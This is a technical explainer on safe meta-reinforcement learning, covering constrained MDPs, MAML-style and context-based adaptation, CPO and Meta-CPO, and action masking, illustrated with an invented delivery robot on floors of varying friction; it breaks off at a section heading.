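# Safe meta-reinforcement learning: adapting quickly to new tasks under cost constraints

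## What does it mean to adapt safely to a new task?

Safe meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience while keeping a measured cost, such as collisions or time above a speed limit, within a set bound. It builds on meta-reinforcement learning, which uses long practice on a family of tasks to speed up learning on the next one, and on safe (or constrained) reinforcement learning, which aims to keep costs within a bound but usually trains an agent at length on a single task. Khattar, Ding and colleagues (2024) observed in *A CMDP-within-Online Framework for Meta-Safe Reinforcement Learning* that work on meta-learning had not adequately addressed constraint violations, and that the usual algorithms for constrained problems had no efficient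 way to generalize to unseen tasks.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot cook. Kitchens differ from home to home, so the robot has to learn something in each new one. Learning from scratch would take too long, and an untrained robot's near-random movements could be dangerous. To address this, they describe having the robot practice first in many other kitchens, in simulation or under human oversight. They call the example aspirational, since real applications are narrower, mostly robot arms and walking robots. Practice shortens the learning in a new kitchen but doesn't eliminate it, and safe meta-reinforcement learning deals with what the robot may do while it is still learning there.

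### Rewards, costs and limits

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The standard mathematical model of its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each time step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$, such as a robot's position and speed, and picks an action $a_t$. The environment returns a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$ and moves to a new state with probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ of each action in each state. In most current work the policy is a neural network whose parameters $\theta$, its numerical weights, determine these probabilities. An episode is one run from a starting state.

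The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted reward,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expectation averages over the randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's responses.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost function $c(s_t,a_t)$ and a limit $d$. The expected total cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same form as $J(\pi)$, with $c$ in place of $r$, and the problem becomes

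$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own limit. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) brought this formulation to neural-network policies for simulated robots. One motivating example was a factory arm learning to assemble a new product, which could damage itself, wreck the plant around it or hurt someone if it explored freely.

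The constraint limits only an average, so episodes with few violations can offset episodes with many. Discounting also gives later violations less weight. With $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the total, while a collision at the start adds 1.

In safe meta-reinforcement learning, each task $i$ is a CMDP with its own dynamics, rewards, costs and cost limit $d_i$, drawn from a task distribution $p$. Tasks usually share the same states and actions. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) points out that physical quantities such as friction and joint damping vary continuously, so a single robot can face infinitely many tasks.

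### Learning how to learn a task

Meta-reinforcement learning has two phases. In meta-training, the agent learns how to adapt by practising on many tasks from the distribution. In adaptation, it learns a new task from a handful of episodes, starting from the meta-policy that meta-training produced. Beck and colleagues illustrate the gain with an agent that has to find a goal somewhere on a circle around it. After meta-training, the agent needs a few episodes to find a new goal, whereas an ordinary algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions. However, meta-training requires a great deal of data, and the resulting agent is less able to handle tasks unlike those in training.

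Surveys, among them Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, sort the methods by where the adaptation takes place. In the gradient-based family it takes place in the policy's parameters. The best-known member is model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced for image classification and regression as well as reinforcement learning. MAML looks for a starting point $\theta$ from which a step or two of ordinary learning goes a long way. On task $i$ the agent runs a few episodes with the starting policy $\pi_\theta$, estimates from them the direction in which expected reward rises fastest, and takes a step of size $\alpha$ that way:

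$$\phi_i=\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta \hat J_i(\pi_\theta).$$

Here $\hat J_i$ is the estimate of expected reward on task $i$, and $\phi_i$ holds the adapted parameters. Meta-training then chooses $\theta$ so that the adapted policies do well on average:

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{i\sim p}\big[\,J_i(\pi_{\phi_i})\,\big].$$

The algorithm draws a batch of tasks, adapts to each, runs new episodes with the adapted policies, and shifts $\theta$ in the direction that would have raised their reward. Because $\phi_i$ results from a gradient step, the outer update must differentiate through that step, which involves second derivatives. On a new task, the algorithm runs only the inner update, once or a few times. The outer objective includes the reward of the adapted policy but not that of $\pi_\theta$, the first policy the agent runs on the new task.

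In the other family, the parameters stay fixed after meta-training and the policy reads the context, which consists of the states, actions and rewards (and, in safe versions, costs) that the agent has observed so far on the current task. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) trained a recurrent network, whose internal memory carries over from episode to episode within a task, so that it learns through its activations while its weights stay fixed. PEARL, introduced in *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (Rakelly, Zhou and colleagues, 2019), condenses the context into a probability distribution over a hidden task variable, draws one value from it, and acts on that value for a whole episode. *VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) gives the policy the whole distribution, an approximate belief about which task the agent faces,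 so the agent's actions can depend on how uncertain it is.

Beck and colleagues note that MAML can update only after complete episodes, whereas a recurrent policy can change its behaviour at every step. However, MAML's inner update is a general learning rule that, under certain conditions, can still make progress on a task outside the training distribution. A recurrent policy trained on a narrow distribution may generalise badly beyond it.

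### Why trials endanger the limit

Both families need experience of the new task before they can fit it. Zintgraf and colleagues measured how much experience in a small simulated grid, where an agent searches for a hidden goal in episodes of 15 steps. An agent that plans perfectly under its uncertainty matched one that knows the goal from the second episode on, and VariBAD matched it from the third. Posterior sampling, the guess-and-check exploration that PEARL is modelled on, needed six episodes. Wrong guesses in that grid waste some steps, but where actions have costs, they can also break the constraint.

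In an invented example, a delivery robot moves at $u/\mu$ metres per second, where $u$ is the thrust its policy chooses, from 0 to 1, and $\mu$ is the floor's friction coefficient, which varies between buildings from 0.25 to 1. The robot does not know $\mu$ when it arrives. An episode lasts 20 seconds, the reward is the distance covered in metres, each second above 1 m/s costs 1, and the limit on total undiscounted cost is $d=2$ per episode. Meta-training has produced a starting thrust of 0.5, which suits a floor with medium friction. On a floor with $\mu=0.25$, the first trial runs at 2 m/s for all 20 seconds and costs 20, ten times the limit. An update that takes the cost into account can then lower the thrust to 0.25, at which the robot moves at 1 m/s and the cost is zero. (A plain MAML update would raise the thrust, since more thrust means more distance.) A PEARL agent that ignores cost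 could do worse. If it first guesses that $\mu=1$, it runs at full thrust, or 4 m/s, for an entire episode before it revises the guess.

The robot does not need to speed to learn $\mu$. A thrust of 0.1 moves it at 0.4 m/s on the slipperiest floor and at 0.1 m/s on the roughest, so one gentle push would reveal $\mu$ without any safety cost. But an objective that counts only the reward after adaptation gives no reason to prefer the gentle push. Some properties of a task also appear only under more extreme conditions. For example, it is hard to learn how well a tyre grips without coming close to a skid.

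Ordinary meta-reinforcement learning often permits reckless adaptation by design. In Beck and colleagues' general objective, $K$ marks the first episode whose reward counts, and all earlier episodes are free exploration. They note that this free period encourages risk-taking, which wastes training resources when the risks materialise. The choice of $K$ matters more when the costs are physical, because a cost limit applied only to the episodes whose reward counts does not cover exploration.

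Even checking whether a policy meets the limit takes trials, because the limit applies to expected cost. For example, a robot with a randomized policy might speed throughout 3 in 10 episodes on average and never in the others. Its expected cost is 6, three times the limit, yet the probability that it never speeds in three trial episodes is $0.7^3$, about 34 percent. An agent that adapts from a handful of episodes will therefore sometimes mistake an infeasible policy for a feasible one.

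### Three requirements that share the word "safe"

The weakest requirement is that the policy the agent finally settles on is feasible for the new task. It does not restrict the policies the agent tries along the way, so it permits the robot's first trial, with its cost of 20. According to Ni and Kamgarpour, a 2024 method by Cho and Sun meets this requirement, guaranteeing that the adapted policy satisfies the constraints but not that the exploration before it does.

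Ni and Kamgarpour require safe exploration, meaning that if adaptation runs the policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K$ on the new task, every one of them, including the first, must be feasible there. This is demanding for gradient-based methods because, as Finn and colleagues noted, each further gradient step needs new samples from the current policy, so every intermediate policy has to run on the real task. Ni and Kamgarpour credit Xu and Zhu (2025) with an earlier guarantee of safe exploration, but that guarantee assumes the test task is known.

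State-wise safety is stricter in a different way, because it requires every state the agent visits to be safe. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) bound the cost of each transition instead of the sum of costs. Their example is a robot that holds a glass and may let go only over a stable surface. Letting go anywhere else breaks the glass, however well other episodes go. More recent work, such as *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also uses a condition that must hold at every time step. In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) bring the requirement to meta-learning but soften it to "with high probability", since an agent that does not know its task can rarely be certain.

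A feasible policy for the delivery robot can be far from state-wise safe. Suppose the floor has $\mu=0.5$ and the robot has finished adapting and knows this. At a thrust of 0.5 it moves at the speed limit of 1 m/s and covers 20 metres in 20 seconds. If it uses full thrust for 2 of those seconds, it travels at 2 m/s during them, covers 22 metres and incurs a cost of 2, which is within $d$, so the policy is feasible. Another feasible policy decides at the start of each episode, with probability 0.1, to drive at 2 m/s throughout, and otherwise drives at 1 m/s. Its expected cost is $0.1\times 20=2$ and its expected distance is again 22 metres, but on average one trip in ten breaks the speed limit from beginning to end. The CMDP does not distinguish between these two policies. A robot that never exceeds 1 m/s covers at most 20 metres, so the best feasible policy on this floor has to break the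 speed limit.

Setting $d=0$ closes this gap when costs are never negative, because an expected cost of zero then means that violations have probability zero. However, the agent must then avoid every violation while it still knows little. Some formulations only appear to be state-wise. For example, *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular "state constraint" that limits the expected discounted number of unsafe states visited. Unless its threshold is zero, this is a CMDP constraint with a particular cost, and it permits occasional unsafe states just as the robot's limit permits two fast seconds.

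How strictly a constraint applies and how early it applies are separate choices. Zhao and colleagues divide state-wise methods into those that reach state-wise safety only once learning has converged and those that maintain it throughout. They report that the methods that maintain it are generally more conservative, and either require substantial prior knowledge of the environment or expand cautiously from a starting policy that is already safe. If an agent maintains state-wise safety throughout adaptation, and only unsafe states carry a cost, then every policy it runs has zero cost and safe exploration follows for any limit. Safe exploration does not guarantee state-wise safety, as the robot with its two fast seconds shows.

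Ni and Kamgarpour observe that some methods train a meta-policy to meet the constraints in expectation over tasks, while others train it to meet them on every task. Under the first approach, a policy can exceed the speed limit on every slippery floor if its costs on rough floors are low enough to keep the average within the constraint.

### A policy that is safe on every task

An agent that must not violate the limit in its first episode needs something to run before it knows where it is. The natural candidate is a common safe policy: a single policy $\pi_s$ that is feasible, with room to spare, on every task in the family. Formally, there is a number $\xi>0$ such that

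$$J_{C,i}(\pi_s)\le d_i-\xi\quad\text{for every task } i.$$

The number $\xi$ is the margin. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that such a policy exists and call this the simultaneous Slater condition, after Slater's condition for a single constrained problem. Their example is a driving policy that avoids all collisions on every task, though a given family of tasks may not have such a policy.

A constant thrust of 0.25 keeps the delivery robot from exceeding 1 m/s even on the slipperiest floor, so its cost is zero on every floor and its margin is the whole limit, 2. If the robot adds one second of full thrust per episode, the cost rises to 1 on every floor except the roughest, and the margin drops to 1. The worst task determines the margin, however rare that task is. When costs cannot be negative, the margin cannot exceed the limit $d$, so a limit of zero leaves no margin. A proof that relies on a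 positive margin therefore does not apply to a zero-violation requirement unless cost is measured differently.

This caution reduces the distance the robot covers. On a floor with $\mu=1$, a thrust of 0.25 covers 5 metres per episode, while full thrust would cover 20 metres without breaking the speed limit. The 15-metre difference is the optimality gap of the common safe policy on that floor. The robot cannot run the best policy for the rough floor everywhere, since full thrust incurs a cost of 20 per episode on any floor with a lower $\mu$. Adaptation has to move the robot from the safe policy towards the best feasible one for its current floor, and the margin allows the first moves in that direction before the robot has learned much.

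To say how far such a move goes, most of the literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two policies $\pi'$ and $\pi$ in a state $s$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\sum_a \pi'(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they choose actions with the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. If a starting policy picks "slow" and "fast" with probability 0.5 each and an adapted policy picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence of the adapted policy from the starting one is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so the KL divergence is not strictly a distance. It does give an upper bound on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the action probabilities. That distance is 0.4 in this example,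 and the bound is $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, or about 0.43.

Achiam and colleagues average the divergence between the old and new policies over the states that the old policy visits. They proved that the new policy's expected cost is at most an estimate computable from the old policy's data plus a term that grows with this average divergence. A small step from a policy with known cost can therefore raise the cost only by a limited amount, so their gradient method, constrained policy optimization, limits the divergence at every update.

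Keeping the KL divergence finite can conflict with safety. The divergence of the target policy from the starting policy is infinite if the target policy takes some action that the starting policy never takes. Khattar and colleagues' guarantees depend on the divergence between each task's best policy and a shared starting policy, so they require the starting policy to give every action at least some small probability $\varrho$ in every state. Suppose the delivery robot can choose only between thrusts of 0.25 and 1, and chooses 1 with probability $\varrho=0.1$ at each second. On the floor with $\mu=0.25$, its expected cost is 2, just within the limit, so the starting policy is feasible. But the robot has a $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 percent, chance of reaching 4 m/s at least once in a 20-second episode.

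## In which phase are violations allowed?

The delivery robot damages nothing if it reaches 4 m/s in a simulator, but it may hurt someone if it does so in a real corridor on its first trial. A CMDP gives both events the same cost, so the claim that a method "satisfies the constraints" means little unless we know whether it covers meta-training, every trial during adaptation, or only the policy that adaptation ends with.

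A method can include a constraint in its training objective and still violate it during training. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Efficient Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, search for a meta-policy that meets the cost limit, up to a tolerance, on every task in the distribution. Their guarantee covers the solution of that search and the policies adapted from it, but not the policies the agent runs during meta-training, which took about 300 iterations in their experiment with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* (2024) likewise builds constraints into meta-training to find safer starting parameters for new tasks.

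### Where the violations happen

Ni and Kamgarpour let the agent violate any constraint in a simulator that it can query at will, but they require every policy it then runs on the real task to be feasible. They also assume that the real task comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. In Li and colleagues' setting, the agent faces a new task in each episode and has no practice episodes on it. Their state constraints must hold from the first step, but only with high probability over both the task distribution and the agent's own choices. If the allowed failure probability is 1%, the agent could still violate the constraints every time it meets a task that appears once in two hundred episodes.

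Several methods split the work in a similar way but give weaker or different guarantees on the new task. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the CMDP constraint during online meta-training and finds that cost on new tasks falls as the context grows, which leaves open how high the cost of the first episode may be. *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* trains part of a dynamics model offline, then plans on the new task with confidence sets, ranges of plausible dynamics that shrink as data come in. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) uses training to steer the policy away from high-cost regions and adds a safety filter, which replaces proposed actions that it classifies as unsafe.

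Recorded data can replace the simulator. *MESA* (2021) uses logs of earlier deployments, with states marked safe or unsafe, to learn a safety critic, a function that estimates the future cost, or the probability of a violation, after an action. *Cost-aware Offline Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning with Robust In-Distribution Online Task Adaptation* (Guan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) also meta-trains offline, then uses a policy meant for safe exploration to gather data on the new task. Neither approach adds violations during meta-training, although many may have occurred while the logs were being recorded. Both still need some data from the new task, which a policy must collect by acting there.

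Khattar and colleagues use no separate training phase. Tasks arrive one after another, the agent learns on each, and a meta-algorithm uses the results to choose the starting policy and learning rate for the next. Their theorems bound the average violation across tasks. An average of 1 across ten tasks could mean a violation of 10 on the first task and none afterwards, so this kind of bound suits settings where early failures are tolerable, but not, for example, a robot that breaks the first time it falls.

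The strictest setting forbids unsafe actions at all times, including during training. The agent therefore cannot learn about danger from its own violations and must get that information from another source.

### Is it reasonable to let the agent fail in training?

The argument for unrestricted violations starts from simulation, where a thousand collisions use up only computing time. Ni and Kamgarpour point to existing simulators for robotics, driving and healthcare, where data is easy to collect. An agent that is free to fail can also try policies that no operator would approve on hardware, and some of them may turn out to be the best feasible ones.

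The other argument is that a learner needs examples of failure to predict failure. Suppose the delivery robot practised only at a thrust of 0.25, on floors with friction between 0.25 and 1. It would never exceed 1 m/s, and every cost in its data would be zero. A safety critic could fit that data perfectly by predicting zero cost for every thrust, including full thrust on the slipperiest floor. *Context-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning For Non-stationary Environments*, which proposes a meta-learning method for safe adaptation under changing dynamics, describes a milder form of this problem, in which unsafe records are rare because violations are expensive.

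This second argument depends on what the agent has to learn. If the designer specifies the cost rule and the agent learns only how thrust maps to speed, one gentle push is enough. The agent needs examples of failure when it must learn the cost, or when the dynamics near the danger differ from those elsewhere, as with a tyre close to a skid.

The main worry about allowing violations in simulation is that the simulator may be wrong. Suppose it covers friction from 0.25 to 1, and meta-training has found the common safe policy, a constant thrust of 0.25. On a real floor with $\mu=0.24$, the robot moves at about 1.04 m/s for the whole episode and incurs a cost of 20, ten times the cost limit, on its first trial. The margin $\xi$ of 2 doesn't help, because it is a margin in expected cost, and this cost jumps from 0 to 20 as soon as the robot exceeds the speed limit. *Runtime Learning Machine*,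 a paper on learning directly on physical plants, treats the gap between simulation and reality, along with unknown unknowns, as an open safety problem.

The standard response is to train on a range of simulated conditions. Ni and Kamgarpour give the example of robot-hand manipulation, where researchers draw surface friction and joint damping from uniform, log-uniform or truncated Gaussian distributions over bounded intervals. A wider interval protects against more simulator errors, but a single policy that is safe across the whole interval must then be more cautious, or may not exist. Someone also has to choose the bounds and which quantities to vary.

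Some robots also learn on the real machine, where violations matter in every phase. An article on Robohub, a robotics site, notes that ordinary reinforcement learning explores by adding randomness to its actions, typically from a Gaussian distribution. It argues that robots must always avoid the resulting violations, since these often cause major damage. Such robots need a safety guarantee that also covers meta-training.

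### Masked FTLPP and all-time safety

In *All-Time Safety and Sample-Efficient Meta Update for Online Safe Meta Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Xu and Zhu (2025) study physical agents, such as mobile robots, that face tasks in sequence and must be safe throughout. Their method, masked Follow-the-Last-Parameter-Policy (FTLPP), combines an action mask with a way of choosing the starting parameters for each new task.

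The mask is a function that the agent applies to its learned policy before it draws an action. It lowers the probability of unsafe actions to what Yuan and colleagues call a "sufficiently small value". A generic mask of this kind, written here only to show the mechanism, multiplies each action's probability by a factor $m(s,a)$ and rescales:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}m(s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)},$$

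where $m(s,a)$ is 1 for a safe action and a small number $\epsilon$ for an unsafe one. Take the delivery robot that chooses full thrust with probability 0.1 each second, on the floor with $\mu=0.25$. With $\epsilon=0.001$, the probability of full thrust falls to about 0.00011 per second. The chance of reaching 4 m/s at least once in a 20-second episode drops from 88 percent to about 0.2 percent.

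Over 1,000 episodes, though, the chance of at least one such violation rises back to about 89 percent. What counts as "sufficiently small" therefore depends on how long the robot will run. Keeping the probability of an unsafe action below $\delta/N$ at each step is enough to keep the chance of any violation in $N$ steps below $\delta$. For the robot's 20,000 steps and a 1 percent tolerance, this limit is one in two million. A probability of exactly zero would remove the risk, but it would make the KL divergence of the unmasked policy from the masked one infinite.

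A mask can do all this only if there is a way to distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones in each state, which a limit on expected total cost does not provide. The robot's limit of 2 permits two seconds of speeding per episode but does not specify which two. A mask that blocks all speeding enforces a stricter rule, closer to state-wise safety. A mask also has to account for later consequences. A hopping robot that has tipped too far may fall whatever it does next, so the mask has to block the earlier action that tipped it.

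Other safety methods get this information in different ways. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) computes it for robot arms by finding a collision-free region around the arm's current joint configuration, then confines the policy to that region. *Progressive Safeguards for Safe and Model-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2024) acknowledges that, like most approaches, its method needs some prior high-level knowledge of the unsafe elements in the environment, for example that the agent can detect them.

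Changing tasks make the requirement harder to meet, because an action's safety can depend on the task. Full thrust is safe on the floor with $\mu=1$ but makes the robot four times too fast on the floor with $\mu=0.25$. If the mask is based only on the range of possible friction values, it has to block every thrust above 0.25, which leaves the robot no faster than the common safe policy. Once a gentle push has shown that $\mu$ is at least 0.5, the mask could allow thrusts up to 0.5. Learning the mask from failures would reintroduce the violations that all-time safety is supposed to exclude, unless the failures come from a simulator or old records.

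The other half of the method deals with what the agent carries from one task to the next. The paper assumes that tasks form a Markov chain, meaning that the probability of the next task depends only on the current one. Yuan and colleagues treat the choice of meta-parameters as a separate reinforcement learning problem, where the state is the current task and an action is a choice of starting parameters for the next one. A policy for this problem is called a "parameter policy".

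The order of tasks matters. Suppose the delivery robot's floor is either wet ($\mu=0.25$) or dry ($\mu=1$) and changes from one day to the next with probability 0.1, so that over time half the days are wet. A single compromise starting thrust of 0.6 would give a proposed speed of 2.4 m/s on every wet day. A parameter policy could instead set the starting thrust to 0.25 after a wet day and 1 after a dry one. The proposed speed would then be unsafe only when the floor has just turned wet, on about 5 percent of days. The mask has to block the unsafe proposals on those days, which requires information about the current day's floor.

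Each decision in this outer problem takes a whole task, so a robot that has worked through 100 tasks has only 99 transitions to learn from. To improve sample efficiency, Yuan and colleagues solve the problem with an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from data that other policies generated. The agent can therefore reuse what happened under its earlier choices of parameters.

Yuan and colleagues evaluated masked FTLPP on four environments from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of simulated test problems. In Frozen Lake an agent crosses a grid with holes in the ice, and in Acrobot it swings up a two-link pendulum. Half-Cheetah and Hopper are simulated robots that run and hop. They compared the method with Meta SRL, a name that Khattar and colleagues also use for their problem, and with variants of FTML and SAILR. FTML ("follow the meta leader") picks the meta-parameters that would have done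 best on all tasks so far, and SAILR overrides actions that seem too risky compared with a backup policy. The environments include small and large action spaces, but none uses the physical agents the method was designed for.

### The methods by phase

The table lists when each method's safety requirement applies. For Cho and Sun, it follows Ni and Kamgarpour's account.

| Method | When the safety requirement applies |
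|---|---|
| Cho and Sun | At the end of adaptation |
| *Constrained Meta Agnostic Reinforcement* | In the meta-training objective, for safer starting parameters |
| Xu and Zhu | To every adapted policy, once meta-training is complete |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | To every policy run on the new task; never in the simulator |
| Li and colleagues | At every step on a new task, with high probability over tasks |
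| *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | In the meta-training objective, with cost falling during adaptation |
| *Context-aware Safe Reinforcement Learning For Non-stationary Environments* | During adaptation |
| *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control* | During adaptation, after offline training |
| Kwon and colleagues | As a penalty in training and a filter on actions |
| *MESA* | During adaptation, after meta-training on recorded data |
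| Guan and colleagues | During adaptation, after meta-training on recorded data |
| Khattar and colleagues | Across the whole sequence of tasks, on average |
| Yuan and colleagues | At all times, training included |

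## How do constrained gradient steps work inside meta-learning?

MAML's inner update follows only the reward gradient, so it speeds up the delivery robot even on a slippery floor. Subtracting a multiple of the cost from the reward can help, but someone has to choose the multiple. Achiam and colleagues tried fixed multiples on Ant-Circle, where a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs cost for leaving a narrower safe zone. With a multiple of 1, the robot pursued reward and accumulated very large costs. With a multiple of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward. The choice is harder for a family of tasks, since a multiple that suits one floor may be far too lenient on another.

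Constrained updates apply the cost limit as a constraint at every step. Meta-CPO and C-MAML, two methods from 2024, use such updates inside MAML. Both draw on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues designed for learning a single task.

### The CPO step

At each step, the agent runs its current policy $\pi_k$ for some episodes and uses the data to predict the cost of nearby policies. The prediction relies on the cost advantage $A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)$, which is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ instead of following $\pi_k$ there. For a candidate policy $\pi$, the predicted cost is

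$$J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \pi_k,\;a\sim\pi}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big].$$

The actions in this average come from the new policy, but the states come from the old one, because the agent has no data yet on which states the new policy would visit. The prediction is good near $\pi_k$ and gets worse further away, so CPO also limits the average KL divergence between the new policy and $\pi_k$.

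Solving this problem exactly is impractical for a neural network with thousands of parameters. CPO replaces the predicted reward and cost with straight-line estimates around the current parameters $\theta_k$, and the KL divergence with a quadratic one. If $x=\theta-\theta_k$ is the change in parameters, the step solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x\quad\text{subject to}\quad b^\top x\le q,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^\top H x\le\delta.$$

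Here $g$ and $b$ are the gradients of reward and cost, $q=d-J_C(\pi_k)$ is the slack (how far the current policy's cost lies below the limit), $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence, and $\delta$ is the KL limit. When the constraints leave room for a step and the KL limit binds, the solution is

$$x=\frac1\lambda H^{-1}(g-\nu b).$$

The multipliers $\lambda$ and $\nu$ correspond to the KL limit and the cost limit. CPO computes both from scratch at every update, so $\nu$ replaces the hand-picked penalty and changes with the current slack.

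For example, if a policy has two parameters, $H$ is the identity matrix and $\delta=0.5$, a step can have length at most 1. Suppose the reward gradient is $(1,0)$, the cost gradient is $(0.8,0.6)$ and the slack is 0.5. Without the cost limit, the best step is $(1,0)$, which raises the estimated reward by 1 and the estimated cost by 0.8, more than the slack. The constrained step is about $(0.92,-0.39)$, which uses all the slack and keeps 92 percent of the estimated reward gain. Reducing the second parameter offsets part of the cost increase without affecting the estimated reward. Shortening the unconstrained step until it fits the slack would give $(0.625,0)$ and keep only 62.5 percent of the gain.

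The multiplier $\nu$ is about 0.45 in this example, so 0.01 of additional slack would raise the estimated reward by about 0.0045.

A policy that already exceeds the cost limit has negative slack. If the excess is 0.5, CPO can still find a step that brings the estimated cost back to the limit, about $(0.12,-0.99)$, but this step gives up most of the reward gain. If the excess is 1.2, no permitted step is enough, because the estimated cost can fall by at most 1. CPO then drops the reward objective and moves straight against the cost gradient as far as the KL limit allows. In the example, this recovery step is $(-0.8,-0.6)$, which lowers the estimated reward by 0.8 and leaves the policy 0.2 over the cost limit. A policy that starts far over the limit therefore needs several recovery steps, and the agent has to run an infeasible policy to collect the data for each.

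Because the linear estimates are rough, CPO ends each update with a line search that shortens the proposed step until predictions from sampled data meet the constraints.

### How much CPO guarantees

Achiam and colleagues proved that if $\pi_{k+1}$ solves the problem before the straight-line approximation, then

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The extra term can be big. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, it is about 1,400 times $\epsilon_C$, so an $\epsilon_C$ of only 0.01 permits an excess of 14. They also derived a stricter update that stays within the limit if it starts there, by adding a penalty for KL divergence to the predicted cost. With a discount factor close to 1, the penalty is so steep that the steps may become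 very small, and CPO gives up the strict guarantee in exchange for larger ones.

In practice, CPO kept the cost much closer to its limit than its bound guarantees. Achiam and colleagues trained a point mass, a four-legged robot and a simple humanoid to run in circles within a safe zone. They also trained the first two to collect apples while avoiding bombs. The cost settled close to the limit in every case. In most of these experiments, they left some room for error by constraining an inflated cost, which added a learned probability of soon entering an unsafe state. Without the inflation, CPO still came close to meeting the true limit.

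Their baseline was a primal-dual method, which carries the multiplier over from one update to the next:

$$\nu_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\nu_k+\alpha\,(J_C(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

The penalty multiplier grows while the cost is above the limit and shrinks while it is below. On Ant-Circle, this method kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose faster than the multiplier and exceeded the limit. This lag matters more in meta-learning, where adaptation may consist of only a few updates.

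### Meta-CPO: differentiating through a constrained step

*Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming* (Cho and Sun, 2023; AAAI 2024) uses CPO in both loops of MAML. In the inner loop, the agent starts task $i$ with parameters $\phi_i^0=\theta$ and takes $K$ CPO steps. Before each step, it runs its current policy on the task to estimate the gradients and the slack. In the outer loop, another CPO step updates $\theta$ to improve the adapted policies' estimated reward, averaged over the sampled tasks, subject to a constraint on their average cost.

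The outer constraint limits only the average cost of the adapted policies, so some can exceed the limit if others stay well below it. Cho and Sun describe the outer step as finding a point in the intersection of the tasks' constraint sets, which is a stronger condition than the averaged constraint.

The outer step also depends on how the adapted parameters change with $\theta$. Plain MAML computes the adapted parameters with an explicit formula, so the chain rule applies directly. Meta-CPO instead gets them by solving an optimisation problem in which the reward gradient, the cost gradient and the slack all depend on $\theta$. Treating the adaptation step as a fixed vector would miss these effects.

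Differentiable convex programming obtains the missing derivative from the conditions that hold at the solution. In the two-parameter example, these are

$$g-\nu b-\lambda x=0,\qquad b^\top x=q,\qquad \tfrac12 x^\top x=\delta.$$

The left-hand condition is one equation per parameter, so there are four equations for four unknowns: the two components of $x$, and $\lambda$ and $\nu$. To find how the solution responds to the slack, differentiate each equation with respect to $q$, with a prime marking the rate of change:

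$$\nu' b+\lambda' x+\lambda x'=0,\qquad b^\top x'=1,\qquad x^\top x'=0.$$

These equations are linear in the unknown rates, and solving them gives $x'\approx(0.45,1.06)$. If a change in the starting policy adds 0.1 to the slack, the adapted parameters shift by about $(0.045,0.106)$, in addition to the change in the starting point. The software that Cho and Sun use does the same for larger problems. It rewrites each CPO step in a standard form, solves it and returns the derivatives with respect to all the inputs. The outer gradient then combines $K$ of these derivatives by the chain rule, one for each inner step.

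When the cost limit binds, more slack allows more reward after adaptation, so this derivative favours starting policies with low cost. With a slack of 0.9, the unconstrained step already satisfies the limit, so the derivative with respect to slack is zero. At a slack of exactly 0.8, where the limit begins to bind, the derivative jumps and is undefined. Xu and Zhu later replaced this approach with a closed-form update.

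### The claim of monotonic improvement

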